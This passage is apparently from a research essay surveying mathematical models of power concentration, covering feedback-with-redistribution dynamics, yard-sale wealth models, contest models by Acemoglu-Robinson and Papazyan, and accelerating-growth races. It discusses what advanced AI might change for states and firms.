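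The $t$ on the right is the redistribution rate, not time. The first term is the feedback. It raises an actor's growth rate by $a$ per unit of share, and subtracting the average keeps the total fixed. The second term pulls every share towards $1/N$.

Without redistribution, the model behaves much like the game for power. An even split is unstable, so small departures from it grow. A tie among only some of the actors is a saddle point, where some small departures grow and others shrink. Monopoly is stable.

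With redistribution, a small departure from the even split grows at the rate $a/N - t$. Equality is therefore stable if $t > a/N$. But one actor's dominance may be stable at the same time. To see this, give a leader the share $x$ and divide the rest equally among its rivals. The equation then reduces to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (Nx - 1)\left[\frac{a\,x(1-x)}{N-1} - \frac{t}{N}\right].$$

The leader's share stops changing at $x = 1/N$, which is equality, and wherever the bracket is zero, which requires $x(1-x) = t(N-1)/(aN)$. Since $x(1-x)$ is never larger than one quarter, a dominant actor can persist only while

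$$t \le \frac{aN}{4(N-1)}.$$

With ten actors, $a = 0.5$ and $t = 0.1$, equality is stable because $t$ is greater than $a/N = 0.05$. The bracket is zero when the leader's share is about 23.5 or 76.5 per cent. A leader with nine equal rivals falls back to 10 per cent if it starts below 23.5 per cent, and settles near 76.5 per cent if it starts above. The state at 23.5 per cent is a saddle, because the leader's distance from it grows at a rate of about 0.04 while inequality among the nine rivals shrinks at a rate of about 0.075.

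Keeping ten actors and $a = 0.5$, the outcomes depend on the redistribution rate as follows:

| Redistribution rate $t$ | Even split | One dominant actor |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Repeller | Stable, with over 90% |
| 0.05 to 0.139 | Stable | Stable, with between 90% and 50% |
| Above 0.139 | Stable | Cannot persist |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on how power is already distributed. A redistribution rate of 0.06, for example, is enough to preserve equality against small disturbances, but undoing an established dominance takes a rate above 0.139. The ratio between the two thresholds is $N^2/(4(N-1))$, which is 2.8 for ten actors and about 25 for a hundred. For two actors it is 1, so there is no middle range. Concentration is therefore hard to reverse in the limited sense that a policy strong enough to prevent it can be too weak to undo it. At $t = 0.1$, a one-off intervention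 could still work if it cut the leader's share below 23.5 per cent and spread the proceeds evenly.

In this model, two dominant powers cannot remain in a stable balance, whatever the redistribution rate. If two actors are level with each other and ahead of the rest, any gap that opens between them grows at a rate of $a$ times their lead over the others. Anyone who expects AI to produce a lasting duopoly, for instance of the United States and China, would have to assume a different rule.

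If the rates are annual, a leader that starts with 25 per cent of all power takes about 57 years to reach half. Multiplying both $a$ and $t$ by ten cuts this to just under six years but does not change any threshold share, because the thresholds depend only on the ratio of $t$ to $a$. If AI raised $a$ tenfold while $t$ stayed at 0.1, equality would become unstable and the eventual winner would hold about 98 per cent of all power. For this kind of argument to work, AI would therefore have to speed up the feedback more than it speeds up the spread of technology and the response of governments.

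In this example, the balanced state is either stable or a repeller, so the comparison of balanced power to a saddle does not fit. The saddle in the middle range is a lopsided state that marks the tipping point. More generally, if the actors are interchangeable, each has a single quantity of power, and the rule is smooth, then by symmetry every small departure from an even split grows or fades at the same rate. The even split therefore cannot attract in some directions and repel in others. It can be a saddle only if each actor has at least two quantities, such as wealth and technology, or the rule treats the actors differently.

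### Concentration by luck

Wealth can concentrate even when every transaction is a fair bet. In each round of the yard-sale model, two randomly chosen agents bet a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth on a fair coin toss. In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015) report their earlier proof that inequality in this model rises until one agent owns everything.

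A small calculation explains this result. Suppose an agent with 100 units repeatedly stakes 20 per cent of its wealth against richer agents. A win and a loss, in either order, leave it with 96. Its typical wealth therefore falls, although its average wealth does not change because rare winning streaks make up for the usual decline. The richer agent stakes a smaller fraction of what it owns, so it can survive a longer run of losses.

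Because every bet in this model is fair, an agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share, so the agent that starts richest is the most likely winner but not a certain one. An agent with 40 per cent of the wealth wins 40 per cent of the time, while in the game for power an actor with 40 per cent always beats rivals with 35 and 25. A model of this sort can support a confident prediction of extreme concentration but reveal little about who will benefit.

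Physicists call it "wealth condensation" when one agent accumulates a sizeable fraction of all wealth. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) credits Bouchaud and Mézard with first describing it, in 2000, in a simple model of trading and redistribution. Later work also added redistribution to the yard-sale model. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) describes a scheme in which each agent pays a tax proportional to its wealth and receives a benefit proportional to the average wealth. This exerts the same kind of pull as the second term in the ten-actor example. With fair coins, it prevents condensation, and wealth settles into a steady but unequal distribution.

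Boghosian and colleagues then bias the coin, so that the richer agent's chance of winning rises with the gap in wealth. A single oligarch appears once this advantage exceeds the redistribution rate. The oligarch's share of wealth starts from zero and grows as the advantage gets larger, while the other agents divide the rest. An earlier model by Moukarzel and colleagues gave the richer agent the same advantage however small the gap was. In that model, the economy jumps to one agent owning everything.

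Whether the transition is smooth or abrupt matters for claims about irreversibility. If an oligarch's share shrinks smoothly to zero as redistribution increases, the policy that would have prevented the oligarchy can also dissolve it. In the ten-actor example the transition is abrupt, so dissolving an oligarchy takes more redistribution than preventing one. Nobody knows which kind of transition AI would produce, and evidence of feedback alone would not settle the question, because both kinds of model contain feedback.

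The result also depends on who trades with whom. In the standard yard-sale model, any agent can trade with any other. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites work by Börgers and Greengard on agents who trade only with their neighbours in a network. In a broad class of such models, several agents become rich, but no two of them can be neighbours and none absorbs all the wealth. By analogy, borders or export controls might leave each region with its own dominant actor instead of producing a single global winner.

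Boghosian and colleagues show that the long-run distribution of wealth in the yard-sale model depends on redistribution per transaction, not per year. This result carries over to AI fairly directly. If AI agents made a hundred times as many risky trades while governments taxed wealth at the same annual rate, redistribution per transaction would fall to a hundredth of its former level. Inequality would then rise even if AI gave the rich no better odds. This argument assumes that the extra trades would produce real gains and losses of wealth, since exchanges at a fair price change nothing in the model. Extending it to power requires the further assumption that wealth brings power.

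### Leads that alternate or freeze

*From oscillations to symmetry breaking in a two-dimensional piecewise-smooth dynamical system* (Satur, 2026) studies a model, related to the game for power, in which a small lead becomes permanent only above a threshold. Two players each divide their presence between two positions and interact only through the positions where they are strongest. A parameter $\alpha$, the level of an external resource, scales what a player keeps there. The leader is the player whose presence is more concentrated.

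Below $\alpha = 2$, the players swap the lead for ever. At $\alpha = 1$, for example, each alternates between about 75 and 57 per cent. At $\alpha = 2$, the difference vanishes and both end up evenly divided between the positions. Above 2, the player who starts ahead stays ahead. Satur proves that the gap, measured in log odds, grows by at least half at each step until it passes a minimum size that depends on $\alpha$. Solving the equations for $\alpha = 2.5$ gives final values of about 82 and 60 per cent.

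Satur proves that these patterns withstand small disturbances, but the evidence that nearly all starting points lead to them is numerical. The model also represents power only loosely, because each player's total presence always equals one and the leader takes nothing from its rival's total. It is mainly useful as a counterexample to the idea that direct competition between leaders must amplify small advantages, since the same rule produces endless overtaking, perfect equality or a fixed hierarchy, depending on a single number.

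### Saddle points in models of AI

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is the closest thing to a published saddle-point analysis of advanced AI. It models the market shares of a few firms that sell access to large language models. A better model attracts more users, whose use generates data that improve the model further. Each firm therefore has two quantities, capability and data, and an even split of the market can be a saddle point only if there are at least two.

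Let $x$ be a firm's lead in capability over the industry average and $z$ its lead in data, both in logarithms. Near the even split, Zhang and Zhang's equations are

$$\dot{x} = -\lambda_{dep}\,x + \lambda_{prod}\,z, \qquad \dot{z} = \lambda_{dem}\,x - \mu_D\,z.$$

The two negative terms make leads fade, as models become obsolete and data go stale. The positive terms are the feedback: data improve capability at the rate $\lambda_{prod}$, and capability attracts data at the rate $\lambda_{dem}$. Equality is unstable when

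$$\lambda_{prod}\,\lambda_{dem} > \lambda_{dep}\,\mu_D.$$

In that case one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, because their sum, $-(\lambda_{dep} + \mu_D)$, is always negative. The even split is therefore a saddle. If a firm is ahead in data and behind in capability in just the right proportion, the two deviations cancel out over time, but almost any other deviation grows. Zhang and Zhang refer to a saddle in their proof, which their equations support, but to a "source" (a repeller) when they discuss their simulations.

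Zhang and Zhang simulate four firms and vary the ratio between the efficiency with which firms turn usage into data and the rate at which data go stale. Below a ratio of about 1.5, a firm's 10 per cent head start in data fades away. Above 1.5, the head start grows until that firm has nearly the whole market. Equality between the firms is stable at the baseline ratio of 1.2. But Zhang and Zhang chose that value because it lies below the threshold and did not measure it, so the simulation is no evidence about which side of the threshold the real industry is on.

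The threshold itself is also questionable. Zhang and Zhang give an algebraic condition for instability that is supposed to match it, but the ratio enters this condition through a factor that equals 1 whenever the stock of data is in a steady state, so the ratio drops out. With baseline values for the remaining terms, the feedback side is about 1.6 and the restoring side about 0.6, which would make equality unstable in the case where the simulation finds it stable. The restoring force is doubtful too, because it comes from a penalty that makes lagging firms' models lose value faster. Such a penalty should widen gaps rather than close them, and elsewhere in the paper it drives laggards into a "death spiral". The general result that equality breaks down when feedback is stronger than decay still holds despite these problems, but the figure of 1.5 probably should not guide policy.

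Another of their experiments compares a temporary lead with a lasting one. In the baseline, firms that start with very different capabilities converge within about ten years. But if one firm permanently raises its research effort by half, it captures nearly the entire market within five years. The even split is therefore stable against temporary disturbances, but not against a firm that keeps outspending everyone else, and many worries about AI are about such actors.

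*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) makes a similar claim about language models, but without a full stability analysis. It argues that strong network effects in data can create several possible long-run outcomes, so that small initial differences tip the market towards one firm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider rival AI systems seeking outright control and compare the times needed for attack and defence, but their comparison does not involve a saddle point. No published work appears to derive a saddle point in the distribution of political or military power from assumptions about advanced AI. People who describe the balance of power under AI as a saddle point are borrowing the form of the argument from general models such as those above, without values for $a$, $t$ or their equivalents.

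### Where the feedback comes from

These models assume that power brings more power, although they are often cited as reasons to believe it. Karataieva and colleagues wanted to describe a process in which an excess of power brings more power, so they chose a rule with that property, and their theorems show what follows from it. The ten-actor example likewise builds in concentration by making $a$ positive.

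The circularity is easier to see in an AI-specific case, the "concentration equilibrium" proposition in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026). In it, users route tasks to whichever AI systems are most useful, and handling more tasks makes a system more useful later. The proposition concludes that tasks converge on the system with the highest sustained usefulness. This depends on the word "sustained", because feedback alone does not guarantee that a lead will last. Suppose two equally good systems each have usefulness equal to their share of the previous round's tasks. Under softmax routing, a common rule that favours the better option without sending everything to it, a split of 60 to 40 becomes 55 to 45 and then about 52 to 48, so the lead disappears despite the feedback. In this setup, an even split becomes unstable only if usefulness rises more than twice as fast as the share.

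The feedback in these models requires the more powerful actor to grow faster in percentage terms, because otherwise its share of power does not rise. Suppose one actor has 60 units of power and another has 40. If both grow by 10 per cent, the stronger actor gains 6 units and the weaker one 4, but their shares stay at 60 and 40 per cent. If gains rise with the square root of power, the stronger actor still gains more units, but its share falls. The leading AI company would therefore have to attract more money, chips and users than its rivals in proportion to what it already has, not just more in total.

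It is unclear whether AI research meets this condition, even within a single model. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), quadrupling research compute at a given level of capability only doubles the pace of progress, which limits the advantage of the largest actors. But more capable AI also speeds up research. With the same compute, progress is ten times as fast at the top of the model's capability range as at the bottom. An actor with four times its rivals' compute therefore has a modest advantage at first, but could have a much larger one later if its rivals cannot use or copy its systems.

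Models that predict convergence can have the same weakness. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) proves that gaps between AI developers shrink to zero if, in every round, a trailing developer improves by at least a fixed fraction of its distance from the best score. The gap can then never exceed a fixed multiple of the latest improvement, and because extra effort brings ever smaller improvements, the gap must vanish too. The paper also examines conditions under which developers would catch up, including diminishing returns to effort. This part is more useful because researchers can check whether returns are diminishing without first deciding whether power will concentrate.

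## Contest models: actors who choose how much power to build

The actors in the models so far follow fixed rules. In a contest model, each actor chooses how much power to build by weighing the effort required against a better chance of winning a prize. These models are directly relevant to whether optimisation concentrates power, because every actor in them is an optimiser. The same motive can lead to equality, oligarchy or dictatorship, depending mostly on how many actors there are and how much power each starts with.

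### Two rivals and a narrow corridor

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models a contest between the elite that controls a state and the rest of society. The elite builds state capacity, $s$, such as tax offices and an army. Society builds a capacity to organise, $x$, through parties, strikes or protest. Both capacities lie between 0 and 1, decay without upkeep, and cost more per unit the faster they are built. The two sides then fight over a fixed income, and the elite's chance of winning depends only on the gap, $s - x$.

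Close rivals gain the most from a little extra capacity. On one S-shaped (logistic) curve, for example, an extra 0.01 of capacity raises the chance of winning by 1 percentage point when the sides are level, 0.4 points when the gap is 0.5, and 0.07 points when the gap is 1. Acemoglu and Robinson show that a similar result holds if the outcome depends on the ratio of the two capacities instead of the difference.

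A large gap in capacity discourages both sides equally from building more, because a unit gained by either side changes the gap by the same amount. If their costs were also identical, both capacities would shrink together and the gap would stay the same. The leader pulls away in this model because capacity is more expensive to build below a certain threshold. For example, a state that already has trained tax collectors can extend its tax system more cheaply than a state that has none. The weaker side drops to the threshold first and stops building, and its capacity falls to zero.

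The model has three stable outcomes:

- In an inclusive state, both sides reach full capacity.
- In a despotic state, the elite keeps a fairly high capacity and society has none.
- In a weak state, society keeps a fairly high capacity and the state has none.

The inclusive state ends up with more state capacity than the despotic one, since an elite without rivals has little reason to keep building capacity. The starting points that lead to the inclusive state form a band around the line $s = x$. This band is the "narrow corridor" in the title of Acemoglu and Robinson's 2019 book.

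The same shock can therefore have opposite effects in different places. A war that strengthens the state can push a weak state into the corridor but push a balanced one out of it. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret early modern Europe this way. The Habsburg threat drew the Swiss cantons into a confederation, the Thirty Years War helped Prussia's rulers sideline its representative assemblies, and Montenegro's clans never formed a working state despite constant fighting with the Ottomans. As evidence that inclusive states have more capacity, they estimate that taxes took about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland in 1860, against 5 per cent in Prussia. The comparison is rough because they infer the Swiss figure from central taxes of 1.8 per cent and the share that local governments collected a century later.

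### Papazyan's model, step by step

Papazyan extends the contest to any number of players, $N$, who can represent individuals or groups such as parties and classes. Each period has four steps:

1. Every player inherits a stock of power, $x_i$, between 0 and a cap. The stock decays by a fixed amount $\delta$ per unit of time, whatever its size.
2. Every player chooses how fast to invest in power. Costs are convex, which means that each extra unit of investment costs more than the last. They may also be lower for players who already have more power.
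3. The players fight over a prize worth 1, and player $i$ wins with probability

$$H_i = \frac{e^{\lambda x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda x_j}}.$$

4. The winner consumes the prize, and a new generation takes over.

The formula in step 3 is a softmax, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly power affects who wins. When $\lambda$ is zero, every player has the same chance, and when it is very large, the strongest player almost always wins. The prize doesn't add to the winner's power, so the model leaves out the feedback that mechanical rules include. Papazyan notes that adding this feedback would make unequal outcomes more likely.

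A little extra power raises a player's chance of winning at the rate

$$h_i = \lambda H_i (1 - H_i).$$

Players invest until the marginal cost of investment equals this benefit. When periods are very short, the law of motion is therefore

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = I_i - \delta, \qquad \text{where } C_I(I_i, x_i) = h_i.$$

Here $I_i$ is the rate of investment and $C_I$ is its marginal cost. If even the first unit costs more than $h_i$, the player invests nothing. The marginal upkeep cost $u$ is the marginal cost when a player invests just enough to offset decay. A player's power grows to the cap if $h_i$ is above $u$ and shrinks to zero if $h_i$ is below $u$.

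Papazyan proves that only three kinds of outcome can be stable. Under equality, all players are at the cap on power or all are at zero. In an oligarchy, some are at the cap and the rest are at zero. In a dictatorship, one player holds power, possibly less than the cap, and the others have none. With three players, a close race among all of them leads to equality, a clear leader becomes a dictator, and two close rivals who are well ahead of the third become oligarchs.

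To see why nothing in between is stable, compare the incentives of any two players:

$$h_i - h_j = \lambda\,(H_i - H_j)(1 - H_i - H_j).$$

The last factor is the chance that neither of the two players being compared wins. It is positive when there are three or more players, so the stronger of any two has more reason to invest, and gaps widen even in a close race. Players who start nearly equal end up equal only because the leaders reach the cap and have to stop, which lets the others catch up.

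This makes the cap more important than Papazyan suggests, because a higher cap gives gaps between players longer to grow. Papazyan treats the cap as a simplification and later lets it become arbitrarily large. One of Papazyan's simulations uses $\lambda = 4$, $\delta = 0.1$, a cap of 1, and an upkeep cost of 0.3 for anyone with at least half the cap. With these parameters, a small gap between three near-equal players grows about 4.5-fold while they climb from half the cap to the cap. If the cap were twice as high, the gap would grow about 93-fold. With no cap, the gaps between three rivals who were not exactly tied would keep growing.

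### Why crowding undermines equality

When all $N$ players are at the cap, each wins with probability $1/N$. Equality at full power is stable if this still gives every player enough reason to pay for upkeep:

$$\frac{(N-1)\lambda}{N^2} > u.$$

With $\lambda = 4$ and $u = 0.3$, the left side is 0.306 for 12 players and 0.284 for 13, so equality holds with up to 12 players but not with 13 or more.

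Crowding weakens the incentive because $\lambda H(1-H)$ is largest when a player's chance of winning is one half, that is, when the player is evenly matched with all its rivals combined. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) explains that players have strong incentives when they face a few close competitors and weak ones when they face many. With the same parameters, an extra 0.01 of power adds 1 percentage point to the chance of winning for one of two equal players but only 0.28 points for one of 13, although the upkeep is the same.

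Papazyan also simulates the basin of attraction of each outcome for groups of two to ten players with these parameters. Equality at full power is stable throughout this range, but its basin shrinks as the group grows. The table indicates how quickly, using values calculated from the model's equations. The third column shows how much power a single laggard needs to catch up when everyone else is at the cap.

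| Players | Incentive when all are at the cap | Power a laggard needs (% of cap) | Power of a stable dictator (% of cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 46 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 57 | 78 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 74 | 95 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 94 | 100 |
| 12 | 0.31 | 99 | 100 |
| 13 | 0.28 | Equality fails | 100 |

With ten players, there are 1,024 ways to divide them into fully powerful and powerless, and all are stable. Power is equal in only two of them, the one where every player is fully powerful and the one where every player is powerless.

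The model also has saddle points, but equality at full power is not one of them. With three players, one saddle has two players at the cap and the third at 57 per cent. If one of the leaders loses a little power, it recovers. If the third player gains a little, it rises to the cap, and if it loses a little, it falls to zero. As in the ten-actor example of the previous section, the players have unequal power at this tipping point.

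### The iron law of oligarchy

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels predicted that power in any large enough group ends up with a few people. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. He argued that large groups struggle to coordinate, so they set up hierarchies, and the people at the top accumulate power. Papazyan derives a similar prediction from crowding alone.

The proof lets the cap become arbitrarily large while the upkeep cost approaches some positive level. Equality at full power then stops being stable above some finite group size, but a dictatorship can be stable in a group of any size. A dictator needs more power in a larger group because each powerless player keeps a small chance of winning, and these chances add up. However, the power required grows only with the logarithm of the number of players. In the example, a dictator needs 0.6 units of power against one rival and about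 4.1 units in a group of a million, and wins 92 per cent of conflicts in both cases. If the cap stays at 1, even dictatorship is unstable in groups of more than 614.

Oligarchies also survive in large groups if there are few enough oligarchs. Papazyan's formula for the maximum number appears to contain an algebraic error. It allows 26 equal oligarchs in the example, but each would have an incentive of only 0.148, about half the upkeep cost. Applying the stability condition directly gives a maximum of 12, the same as for equality. So the model limits the number of strong rivals who can coexist, however many powerless people there are.

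Papazyan's claim that equality always breaks down in large societies applies only to equality at full power. Equality at zero power becomes stable in large groups, as long as the first unit of power costs something. With 13 players and the simulated cost function, no player who starts near zero in a group of near-equals gains by building any power.

Other researchers have modelled Michels's own explanation. Perret, Hart and Powers (2020) use simulations in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy* to study how group size drives the evolution of hierarchy. In *Being a leader or being the leader* (2019), simulated groups with a single leader reach consensus faster than groups with an informal hierarchy, and adding members slows them down less. Individuals in the model therefore come to prefer institutional hierarchy. Perret points out in a doctoral thesis that such accounts must explain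 why anyone would agree to follow, since followers receive fewer resources than leaders.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If hierarchy arises because coordination is difficult, better tools for making decisions together could reduce the need for leaders. If it arises because crowding discourages competitors, those tools would help only by changing what actors gain or lose by holding power.

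### When power becomes more decisive

One might expect equality to suffer when power counts for more in a conflict. Among near-equals, the opposite is true. A higher $\lambda$ increases the reward for keeping up, so more players can remain at the cap together. In the limit, only the strongest can win, and nobody can afford to fall even slightly behind. But players who are already well behind lose hope sooner. The following values again assume an upkeep cost of 0.3, and the last column is for a group of three:

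| $\lambda$ | Largest group with stable equality at full power | Power a laggard needs against two rivals at the cap (% of cap) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 57 |
| 8 | 25 | 69 |
| 100 | 332 | 95 |

The second effect depends on the number of players. With ten players, raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 8 makes catching up easier because the main obstacle is crowding, and the power a laggard needs falls from 94 to 87 per cent of the cap. With three players, the same increase makes catching up harder. Papazyan therefore describes a higher $\lambda$ as a solution to a "last-mile problem", meaning that it helps societies that are already nearly equal but speeds up consolidation in unequal ones.

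### Patient players

The players described so far care only about the next conflict. Acemoglu and Robinson also solve a version of their model in which players live longer and plan ahead. The same three outcomes remain stable if the players discount the future heavily, but if they are patient enough, the only stable outcome is full capacity on both sides, and the system reaches it from any starting point. Papazyan reports that in larger groups, too, only equality at full power is stable when players are very patient.

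This happens because players invest for a limited time to reach the cap but benefit indefinitely. A patient laggard therefore keeps building where an impatient one would give up. Papazyan considers this uninformative. Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is realistic, because ruling families die out and states get conquered.

The result shows, however, that better optimisers do not automatically produce more concentration of power. A patient player optimises over a longer horizon than an impatient one, and in these models that leads to more equality. Papazyan also cites a bargaining model by Jeon and Hwang in which dictatorship becomes unstable when agents look far enough ahead.

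The result seems to depend on how power decays. In both models, power decays by a fixed amount, so an extra unit lasts indefinitely without extra upkeep. If conflicts occur continually and players discount the future at a rate $\rho$, that unit is worth about $h/\rho$, which becomes very large as $\rho$ approaches zero, even for a laggard whose $h$ is tiny. If power instead decays in proportion to its size, at a rate $\delta$, the unit is worth $h/(\rho + \delta)$. This never exceeds $h/\delta$, so a patient laggard may still give up. Proportional decay seems more realistic for computer chips, since an actor with twice as many has twice as many to replace.

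### Larger prizes, production and allies

Papazyan's main result also depends on the prize staying the same size as the group grows. If the prize is worth $y$, equality at full power is stable when

$$\frac{(N-1)\lambda y}{N^2} > u.$$

If $y$ grows in proportion to $N$, the left side increases with the size of the group, so equality that is stable for two players is stable for any number.

Papazyan derives this condition in an appendix but argues that the main result survives, because the prize might have to grow very steeply to meet it. In the simulated example, however, an increase of about 0.075 for each additional player is enough, compared with an initial prize of 1. Papazyan also notes that, according to most evidence, economic output grows roughly in line with population.

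The conclusion can reverse. With 100 players and a cap of 1, equality at full power is stable once the prize exceeds about 7.6. Above about 29, a dictatorship is no longer stable, because powerless players gain by starting to build. If the prize per head were the same as with two players, the total would be 50, which is above both thresholds. The iron law therefore applies better to prizes that do not grow with population, such as control of a government or a territory, than to income in general.

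Players can also spend their resources only on building power. Papazyan is working on a version in which they can invest in production, so an actor could get richer instead of getting ahead in the contest. Acemoglu and Robinson extend their own model so that the capacities of the state and society raise total income, which means building power is no longer pure waste.

Neither model allows players to form coalitions, which could have a large effect. Suppose a leader has 1 unit of power and three rivals have 0.4 each, with $\lambda = 4$. If the rivals fight separately, the leader wins 79 per cent of the time. If the rivals could add their power together, they would have 1.2 units and win 69 per cent of the time. They would then have to agree on how to divide the prize, and the model does not describe how. The leader could also try to buy off one of the rivals.

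### What AI might change

Neither model includes AI, so applying them to it requires interpretation. The table lists some changes AI could plausibly bring and the direction in which each would push the outcome if everything else stayed the same.

| Possible effect of AI | Change in the model | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The better system wins most conflicts | Higher $\lambda$ | More equals can coexist, but laggards in small groups drop out sooner |
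| Everyone can build power more cheaply | Lower upkeep cost | More equals can coexist and laggards catch up more easily, but any dictator is stronger |
| Mainly the leaders can build power more cheaply | Costs that fall as power rises | More concentration |
| Systems become obsolete faster | Higher $\delta$ | Fewer equals can coexist, and any dictator is weaker |
| AI agents compete in their own right | Higher $N$ | Equality at full power is less stable, unless the prize grows too |
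| Actors plan further ahead | More patience | More equality, if decay does not depend on how much power one holds |
| The economy grows quickly | Larger prize | More equals can coexist, if the contest decides who gets the gains |

Several of these changes could happen together and partly cancel out. Cheap copying of AI systems, for example, would lower costs for everyone but could also add many competitors. If costs fell to a tenth while the number of players rose from three to 300, crowding would outweigh the lower costs. The incentive to keep up would fall from 0.89 to about 0.013, while the upkeep cost would fall only from 0.3 to 0.03.

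It is also uncertain whether actors who use AI would be more patient. An AI system that does not age could plan over centuries. But a company that expects a rival to overtake it within a year, or a developer that expects to replace its current system within months, has reason to discount the future heavily. The models link equality to how much actors care about later conflicts, and greater intelligence alone need not change how much they care.

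With the parameters used above, crowding is not a serious problem among three states or five AI companies, and the main danger is that one of them falls too far behind. But if billions of individuals compete for a fixed prize, at most a dozen could remain powerful together. Both could happen at once, so that a few states or companies keep a stable balance while everyone else has almost no power.

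## Models of a widening lead and of outright seizure

In contest models, laggards can catch up because the leaders eventually reach a cap. Many forecasts about AI assume that no cap is near, so whoever develops advanced AI first keeps extending its lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to take complete control of the world. An actor could reach that point peacefully by outgrowing everyone else, or by taking what others have.

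### When a head start grows

When actors grow at the same percentage rate, their shares stay the same, as in the earlier example of actors with 60 and 40 units of power. An economy that started growing a year before its rival therefore stays a year ahead without gaining share.

If the leader grows faster, its share tends towards 100 per cent, though this can take a long time. A country that starts with 20 per cent of world output and outgrows the rest by 5 percentage points a year would take about 28 years to reach half of world output and about 120 years to reach 99 per cent.

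A lead can also explode when everyone is on the same path, provided that growth itself keeps speeding up. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* with the toy function $E(t) = e^{t^n}$, where $E$ is the size of an economy and $n$ is greater than 1. With $n = 2$ and a follower who starts one unit of time later, the ratio is

$$\frac{e^{t^2}}{e^{(t-1)^2}} = e^{2t-1}.$$

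This is about 20 at $t = 2$ and 148 at $t = 3$, which gives the leader 95 and then 99.3 per cent of their combined output. (MacAskill and Moorhouse measure time from the follower's start, so they give the same ratios one unit earlier.) The ratio rises because an economy on this path grows at the rate $2t$, so a follower one unit behind always grows more slowly by 2. The constant lag in time thus acts like a permanent disadvantage in growth.

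The result depends on $n$. When $n = 1$, growth is exponential and the ratio is constant. When $n < 1$, growth slows over time and the ratio falls towards 1, so the follower catches up.

The result also depends on the length of the lag. With a lag of a tenth of a unit, the leader is only 1.8 times as large as the follower at $t = 3$. To become 100 times as large as the follower, a leader one unit ahead must grow its economy about 2,600-fold, and a leader half a unit ahead must grow it about 17 billion-fold. In a close race, the leader may therefore reach the limits of growth long before it dominates.

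### What would stop a lead from growing

Copying is the most obvious counter-force. Suppose that imitation, leaks and theft together halve the follower's lag in every unit of time. The ratio then peaks at about 6 and falls, even though growth keeps accelerating. This table gives the leader's output divided by the follower's in three cases, each with an initial lag of one unit:

| Time | Exponential growth ($n = 1$) | Accelerating growth ($n = 2$) | Accelerating growth with copying |
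|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 20 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 148 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 1,097 | 2.7 |

Copying has sometimes been very slow. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Britain's output per person rose from about 5 times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times today, although the technology of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached the whole world.

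AI might make copying faster, since anyone who steals a finished model gets years of work at once, but it might also make secrets easier to keep. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that leaks and spying depend on people, and that few people would know anything worth stealing once AI systems did the research. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

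Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is more cautious. It sets military intervention aside and looks only at economics. It concludes that accelerating growth could eventually give the leading country over 99 per cent of world output, but stresses that the country would have to try hard to bring this about. Ordinary trade works against this outcome, because selling AI services or machines to other countries helps them grow too.

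Trade also changes who counts as the leader. If larger economies grow faster because they have more researchers and bigger markets, a trading bloc with 75 per cent of world output would pull away from a country with the other 25. This is one way to understand the requirement, which Hadshar's profile also mentions, that a country start with more than half of world output.

Resource limits can erase a lead or make it permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that solar power from less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could raise world energy use 100-fold, and that solar farms in space could raise it more than a billion-fold. If output tracked energy, a leader one unit of time ahead would have about 27 times the follower's output once its own had grown 100-fold. If each country had its own ceiling, the follower would reach the same level one unit later, closing the gap. But the leader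 could use that time to occupy what the follower needs, such as mineral deposits, sites on the high seas or the best places in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still owes much of its power to that land.

Rivals may also try to stop a leader before it becomes dominant. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a regime in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance can expect the others to sabotage its AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that the threat isn't credible because neither side could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If that is right, rivals who see a lead growing have fewer and more dangerous options than deterrence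 theory suggests.

### A model with two blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts several of these forces into one model of a leading and a following bloc. Let $x$ be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and $z$ its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both in logarithms. If hardware is plentiful and any initial advantages from outside the model have faded, the gaps change according to

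$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \rho x + \lambda_z z.$$

A negative $\lambda$ means that the gap closes on its own as technology spreads. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much AI improves through use, and $\rho$ measures how much use increases as AI improves. Sytsma calls this feedback a flywheel. If both $\lambda$s are negative, parity between the blocs is unstable when $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$. Parity is also unstable if $\lambda_x$ is positive, so that better AI directly speeds up AI research. These equations have the same form as Zhang and Zhang's equations for firms.

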